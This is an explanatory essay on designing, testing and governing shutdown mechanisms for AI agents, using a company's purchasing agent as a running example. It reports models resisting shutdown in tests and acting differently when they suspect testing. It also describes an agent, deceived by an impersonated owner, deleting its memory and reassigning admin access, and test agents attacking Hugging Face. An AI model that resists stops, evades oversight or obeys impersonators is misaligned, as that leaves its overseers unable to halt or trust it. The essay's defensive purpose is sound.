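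Even the lowest of these figures, about one in six, is far above the failure rates that engineers accept for a stop, so a designer can't assume that resistance will be too rare to matter. But the figures don't measure the chance that the purchasing agent will resist its next stop, partly because models often suspect that they are in a test, and there is no good reason to expect resistance at every press.

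### Why the backup must not need cooperation

Training an agent to accept a stop is worthwhile because a cooperative agent can finish a half-recorded payment, list its open orders and tell the clerk about child agents that nobody else knows of. Clear instructions also help and take almost no effort to write. The company should tell the agent that a stop outranks every task, explain what complying involves and remove any deadline that seems to conflict with that rule.

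But every proposal above depends on the AI's goals, which the company cannot check. The proofs apply to agents with a table of values or an explicit score, whereas a language model's goals come from training and nobody can read them directly. Conitzer raises the same concern about his own scheme, warning that training may produce a system that appears to pursue the right objective but does not do so in situations where it has not been tested. Perez describes an instruction to allow shutdown as just one more consideration for the model to weigh, however firm the wording.

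If the primary and the backup both need the model's cooperation, a failure of training disables both at once. Suppose there is a 1 in 50 chance that the model will not cooperate. Two cooperative stops then fail together at least 1 time in 50. If the backup is a block at the bank that fails 1 time in 100 whatever text the model returns, both fail about 1 time in 5,000:

0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002

The calculation holds only if the agent cannot prevent or lift the block. The figure of 1 in 50 is an illustration, but the difference between the two designs is large for almost any figure, and it does not depend on knowing why the model failed to cooperate.

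The company can therefore let the primary stop give the agent a few seconds to finish its current step, because the backup will act if the agent misuses them. The backup should not require anything from the agent, such as a list of open orders or a message that it is ready, since an agent that resists could use either one to delay the halt. If the clerk needs that list, the clerk can get it from the gateway's record of requests after the credentials have stopped working.

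## Testing both stops and deciding who may press them

The timed plan for the purchasing agent works only if the gateway refuses requests after 14 seconds, the timer program can reach the cloud operator, and somebody at the bank answers the telephone. The company should test all of this before it needs the stop, and again after every change to its systems.

### Each stop alone, then the handover

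If both stops are switched on, a quick halt shows only that at least one of them worked. At Salem, for example, a manual trip hid the failure of the automatic one. Staff therefore have to disable one stop to test the other.

| Test | What staff disable first | What they do | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary alone | The timer program | The clerk presses stop | After 14 seconds, the bank and the email provider record nothing new, and the cloud operator lists the program as ended |
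| Automatic backup alone | The stop flag and the command that ends the lease renewals | A colleague starts the timer by hand | Every old credential fails soon after 30 seconds |
| Telephone alone | Both automatic stops and the office network | The second authorised person calls from a mobile phone | The bank and the cloud operator confirm the block |
| Handover | The primary, without telling the clerk | The clerk presses stop and carries on working | The backup halts the agent without anyone asking for it |

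The handover needs its own test because two stops can each work alone while the link between them is broken. Suppose a developer changes the stop page so that it starts the timer only after the agent's server acknowledges the command. Both stops still pass their separate tests, but if the server crashes, no acknowledgement arrives and the timer never starts. A handover test with the server switched off would reveal this.

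Disabling a stop for a test leaves fewer ways to halt the agent, so staff should run most tests on a copy that uses a test account at the bank. The copy may lack faults that the real agent has developed, such as an old credential that nobody listed, so staff should also test the real agent a few times a year, with its payment limit lowered and a colleague already on the phone to the bank.

An idle agent is easy to stop, so the test should recreate the load at the end of the month, when the agent may have 300 invoices waiting, several child agents running and 40 actions queued from a single reply, all on a slow network.

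The test should also be unannounced. Staff who expect a test stay at their desks with the bank's number ready, so they react faster than they would on an ordinary Sunday. The company does have to warn the bank, which might otherwise suspect fraud, and one manager who can call off the test. It should keep the plan out of any mailbox or folder the agent can read, because the agent may behave differently during the test if it has read about it.

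Staff should measure the time from pressing stop to a confirmed halt. Suppose the clerk presses stop at 10:00:00 and the page shows "stopped" one second later. The bank records the last payment at 10:00:09, but a child agent sends an email at 10:00:41, and the outside records do not all confirm the halt until 10:01:20. Staff should record 80 seconds. The slowest of several tests matters more than the average. If nine runs take 12 seconds and a tenth takes 95, the average is about 20 seconds, but a real stop may take 95. Staff should also list whatever was still running or waiting at the end, such as pending payments, timers and child agents.

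A halt also has to last. Perez recounts how an engineer parked a crude oil train on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in July 2013 and set too few hand brakes to hold it without the air brakes. That night the lead locomotive caught fire, and firefighters shut it down, as the railway's instructions directed. No other locomotive was running to keep up the air pressure, so the air brakes slowly released. The train rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people. For the purchasing agent, somebody should check the outside records again the next morning, after any forgotten six o'clock timer would have gone off.

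### Restarting

As with an emergency stop on a machine, resetting the stop must not restart the agent. Whoever restarts it should know why it was stopped and what has changed since.

Aviation has a well-developed version of this rule. The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes, without setting a date for its return. It lifted the ban in November 2020, but each aircraft still needed a list of corrections before it could fly. Perez points out that the return required proof that the risk was gone, not a completed accident investigation. The purchasing company can use the same standard. It must understand the cause well enough to remove it, even if it never learns who sent the fraudulent invoice. Anthropic did something similar with the two models it withdrew in June 2026. It restored access in stages after training a classifier (a program that sorts requests) to block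 the safeguard bypass that had prompted the government's order.

For the purchasing agent, a restart could follow these steps:

1. Find the cause in the saved logs and reproduce the fault on the test copy.
2. Correct it, and check that the copy now handles the same invoice properly.
3. Issue new credentials and confirm that the old ones still fail.
4. Have a second person check that both stops are switched on.
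5. Start the agent with a limit of one payment every ten minutes, and return to the normal limit after a day without trouble.

If nobody finds the cause, the company can leave the agent off, or let it propose payments that a clerk then makes.

The fourth step also matters after a test, because frequent testing makes a stop more reliable only if the people doing it are careful. Somebody might turn off the timer program for a test and forget to turn it back on. If this happens after 1 test in 100 and the company tests monthly, the backup is missing 1 per cent of the time, about twelve times the 0.0008 calculated earlier for random faults.

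### What a run of successes proves

Suppose a stop has worked in every one of *n* tests. A stop that really fails 1 time in 1,000 would pass *n* tests in a row with probability 0.999ⁿ. To claim 99.9 per cent reliability with 95 per cent confidence, the company needs so many tests that this probability is 5 per cent or less:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05
n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

"95 per cent confidence" here means that a stop less reliable than claimed would pass all the tests less than 1 time in 20. Smaller numbers of tests support much weaker claims:

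| Tests without a failure | Highest failure rate they leave plausible, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A year of successful monthly tests is therefore weak evidence. At one test a month, 3,000 tests would take 250 years. If one fails, the company needs about 4,700 tests in total to support the same claim.

Software makes that number easier to reach, because a program can start and stop a test copy every minute and finish 3,000 runs in 50 hours. But those runs would all be much alike. They would show that the command reaches that copy on that weekend, but would leave out the clerk who has to notice the problem and the telephone call to the bank. If the company changes its systems the following week, the results may no longer apply. The runs would also fail to detect an agent that interferes with a stop only when it has read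 that the shutdown is permanent.

### Arguing from the design

Older US launch rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) required a rocket's destruct system to have a "predicted reliability" of 0.999 at 95 per cent confidence. Showing this by testing alone would take about 3,000 tests without a failure, which is impractical if each test destroys a rocket, so the launch company showed it through analysis. It looked for single failure points, which are parts that can disable the system by failing alone, and for sneak circuits, which are unintended electrical paths that might block a command or send one that nobody gave. It then combined the results in a reliability model, which had to be statistically valid and represent the real system accurately.

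The calculation has to include more than the destruct switch. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the equipment that sends the command includes the software, the transmitters, the power supply and even the air conditioning if the equipment can't work reliably without it. The required figure applies from the moment the launch company completes its preflight tests, so the equipment has just been checked. The purchasing company should also include the login system and the clerk's mobile phone in its estimate, and it could test both stops just before giving the agent an unusually risky task.

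Newer rules set stricter requirements when a failure would be more dangerous. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal, the requirement depends on the average number of casualties that a foreseeable failure would cause outside the area the launch company controls. If that number is above 0.01, or one casualty per 100 such failures, the rocket needs a "highly reliable" safety system under section 450.145. If it is between 0.001 and 0.01, the rocket can meet a less demanding section instead. That section, *Safety-critical system design, test, and documentation* in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a design in which no credible fault increases the risk to the public.

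Software is harder to fit into such a calculation because its fault rate is uncertain. The FAA's *Computing System Safety* (2021), which advises launch companies, relies instead on how they develop the software. The company identifies every computing item that affects safety, sets requirements based on how critical each one is, and follows a development process to meet them. This is a reasonable way to reduce mistakes, but it doesn't produce a failure rate.

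The purchasing company can test each of its two stops separately and argue from the design that they fail independently. If each stop passes 300 tests, each probably fails no more than 1 time in 100. If their failures are also independent, both fail together no more than 1 time in 10,000. Showing that by testing the pair directly would take about 30,000 tests. The 600 separate tests are enough only if the stops are independent, which those tests don't show. Staff can check for independence by deliberately disabling something the stops share, such as the company login, and then trying both. Each such test shows whether that failure disables both stops, but it cannot rule out a shared cause that nobody thought of.

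### Who may press

Anyone at Davis station was allowed to press the stop button, yet for more than twenty minutes nobody did. Perez reports that two riders pulled briefly at the trapped man and moved on, and that a transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21 in the morning. Bystanders usually do more to help. In a study of security footage that Perez cites, at least one person intervened in nine of ten public conflicts. Perhaps the riders did not think of the button. The quicker response in July, after the transit authority's reminders, fits that explanation, although two accidents are too few to prove it.

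Letting anyone press a stop also makes misuse more likely. Greater Anglia, a British train operator, counted 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. Modern trains limit this harm. Perez explains that the alarm applies the brakes at a platform, but between stations it alerts the driver, who may continue to the next platform.

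A person who presses a stop also needs to know that somebody has received the signal. In 2013, smoke filled a carriage of a London Underground train at Holland Park station. Passengers pulled the alarm, saw no response, and about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track. The purchasing company's stop page should show what is happening and whom it has alerted. An employee who sees no response may start unplugging equipment, including the machines that hold the logs.

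Restricted access suits systems that are dangerous to stop. After a fire at a Chevron refinery in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown, while the qualified operator in charge of the unit has the authority to order one. Waiting for approval would be too slow for the purchasing agent, which could take 600 actions if the person in charge took five minutes to answer. Restricting access can also exclude the only person present. Perez imagines an AI agent that lets a connected oven overheat while the only person at home is a child without an account. A physical switch on the oven that anybody can use would solve that problem.

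Open access to a stop is most dangerous when the stop is combined with other powers. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break agents built with OpenClaw, the program that deleted Summer Yue's emails. One researcher took the display name of an agent's owner on the chat service Discord. In a channel where the researcher had already made suspicious requests, the agent compared the account's permanent user number with the earlier one and refused. In a new private channel, it had no record of those requests and accepted the name. On the researcher's instructions, it deleted the files that held its memory and settings and reassigned administrative access. The paper is less clear about whether the agent shut down. According to the case summary it complied, but the screenshot's caption mentions only that it began preparing a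 shutdown.

Most of the damage came from the deleted files and the change of administrator. With a halt alone, the owner would have lost some time. The purchasing company can therefore let every employee stop the agent, as long as pressing stop does nothing else. Restarting the agent, deleting its files or changing its settings should require a login with a physical security key. Shapira and colleagues likewise warn against relying on the identity somebody presents, and mention cryptographic checks and multi-factor logins as alternatives. It may be impossible to find out who stopped an escalator, but the stop page can record who pressed stop, which should discourage pranks.

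Other agents should not have access to the stop. In a second case from the same paper, a researcher persuaded an agent to follow a "constitution" in a document the researcher could edit, then added a "security test day" on which the agent tried to manipulate other agents into shutting down. If the purchasing company's stock agent notices something odd, it can alert a person instead.

Employees also need to know how sure they should be before pressing. A needless stop costs the company about 2,000 dollars and a missed one could cost 840,000, so pressing is worthwhile if the chance of that loss exceeds 2,000 ÷ 840,000, or about 1 in 420. If only 40,000 dollars were at risk, the threshold would be 1 in 20. Most people would probably wait for much stronger evidence, especially if they expected blame for a false alarm. The company should give them the rule in advance and promise not to punish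 honest mistakes.

### One person or two

There are good reasons to give the backup to someone other than the person who holds the primary. If one clerk holds both and wrongly believes that the payments are genuine, the clerk will use neither. A fraudster can therefore keep both stops from being used by deceiving that clerk or stealing the clerk's phone. A purchasing manager who holds both and has a target to meet might also hesitate to use either. Perez notes that whoever profits from a system's operation may have little incentive to interrupt it.

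However, two people may each assume the other is acting. Someone also has to find and brief the second person while the agent keeps running, and in a small company nobody else may be awake.

Strict separation also makes it less likely that both stops are usable. Suppose each person is unreachable 10 per cent of the time, independently of the other:

| Arrangement | Somebody can use at least one stop | Both stops are usable |
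|---|---|---|
| One person holds both | 90% | 90% |
| Each person holds one | 99% | 81% |
| Both people hold both | 99% | 99% |

The last arrangement is the most dependable, although less so if both people are away on the same holidays. One stolen login would give a thief access to both stops, but a thief who can only press them can do no more than halt the agent. The danger is that a thief could lift a block or disable a stop. The company should therefore let either person press both stops, but require both people to approve lifting a block or changing a stop.

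### What stopped AI systems in 1,213 incidents

Perez's study of the AI Incident Database gives some idea of how often people leave an available stop unused. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, coded the incidents without access to each other's answers. They recorded whether AI was central to the harm (agreeing on 91 per cent of incidents), what stopped the system (80 per cent), and whether a stop would have been feasible (60 per cent). Perez settled the disagreements under rules fixed in advance, and personally decided disputed cases involving agents or physical harm.

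| Outcome | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Nobody used a stop that was available | 340 |
| A stop was possible, but nobody had provided one | 632 |
| A developer or other private organisation withdrew the system | 76 |
| A government agency or executive ordered a halt | 58 |
| A court ordered a halt | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cut the system off | 34 |
| A built-in technical stop worked in real time | 32 |

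Built-in stops halted fewer than 3 per cent of the systems. In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, somebody could have acted but did not, which supports giving wide access to the stops and clear instructions for using them.

The results for autonomous systems are closer to the purchasing company's situation. About 32 per cent of the 120 systems in this group were stopped, compared with 18 per cent of non-agents. Where a stop was possible but absent, 30 cases lacked the technology and five lacked the legal authority. However, most of those 30 involved vehicles and robots, and only six involved software agents. Perez found just two incidents of a system resisting a stop. In 2022, a Cruise taxi drove away from a police officer, and in 2025, xAI's Grok chatbot kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it.

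The share of cases without a stop, 80 per cent, is partly a result of how Perez defines one. In 2016, a security robot ran into a small child in a Californian shopping mall and then resumed its patrol. The mall withdrew its robots within days, but Perez doesn't count this as a stop because the harm was already over. Another coding choice affects the finding that authority was missing more often than technology, in 506 cases out of 632. Perez coded harm from deepfakes and similar content as a gap in the law, although a reader could reasonably blame the lack of reliable filters.

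The coding is also uncertain. Perez rechecked 24 incidents, mostly harder ones, on which the models had agreed, and changed the coding of five. None of the categories covers a backup that worked after a primary had failed, so the data cannot show how often a second stop would have helped.

### Two halts in the summer of 2026

Hugging Face detected the agents attacking it before OpenAI, their developer, did. OpenAI had been testing about 1,200 agents with reduced safeguards, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. The dates below come from Perez and from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

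| Date | Detection and halting |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face, which has detected and stopped the intrusion, discloses it without knowing the source |
| 20 July | OpenAI traces the attack to its own agents and moves to contain them |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

Hugging Face could block the intrusion without knowing who was attacking, but its stop protected only its own systems. OpenAI could halt the agents, but did not connect them with the attack until a week after it ended. If the agents had broken into another company during that week, that company would have had to detect them too. A monitor on all traffic leaving the test area might have shown OpenAI the problem on the first day.

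Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a month earlier followed almost the opposite course. The company released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, while Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of organisations. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department issued its order about foreign nationals, which also covered Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic objected that the way around its safeguards was narrow and already known. According to the headline of an Axios report that Perez cites, the company had 90 minutes to take Fable down, and it withdrew both models from all users.

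Everyone accepted that Anthropic could halt its models, but they disputed whether the evidence justified a halt and who should decide. At Hugging Face, the need for a halt was obvious, but the people who recognised it had no control over the agents.

### What the law requires

Neither the EU's AI Act nor the proposed AI Kill Switch Act requires an independent second stop. Article 14(4)(e) of the AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to halt it with a stop button "or a similar procedure", so one stop is enough to comply. Another article requires organisations using such a system to suspend it when they have reason to think it presents a risk. But as Perez points out, the AI Act does not specify who may order a halt, on what evidence, or when the system may run again.

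Article 15(4) requires high-risk systems to be resilient to errors and faults. It permits but does not require redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, as a way to achieve this. Resilience is a different aim from stopping. A company could follow the article by running a second copy of its agent on another server, and would then have two copies to stop.

These duties also do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that the EU has postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. An agent that buys office supplies would probably not count as high-risk in any case.

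The AI Kill Switch Act is still a bill, which members introduced in the U.S. Congress as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. The sponsor's draft of 13 July would apply to companies that:

- operate an AI system whose development used more than 100 million dollars' worth of computing;
- make it available to others;
- earned at least 500 million dollars from such technology in the previous year.

The purchasing company would be exempt, though the firm that hosts its model might not be. A company that ignored a shutdown order could face fines of up to $20 million a day. It could ask the government to reconsider within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime.

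Under this draft bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consider requiring companies to be able to move operations that depend on an AI system to a backup system or an earlier version. This ability would keep a service running after a halt, but it would not help if the halt failed. The bill does not require the shutdown to be tested in advance and sets no conditions for a restart.

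The draft's definition of an incident could also cause trouble, because the government could order a halt only after an incident "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming is a deliberate search for a system's weaknesses. The attack on Hugging Face began in a test, so a company in OpenAI's position might argue that the government had no power to order a halt. The government could reply that the agents left the test when they broke out, but the draft does not settle whether such a case counts as testing.

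Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found that only seven had binding requirements about stopping. The American reactor rule of 1984 shows that the law can require diverse, independent backups. Lawmakers could adapt its wording for AI, but they would also have to define what makes a backup independent when the AI system may search for a way to disable both stops.
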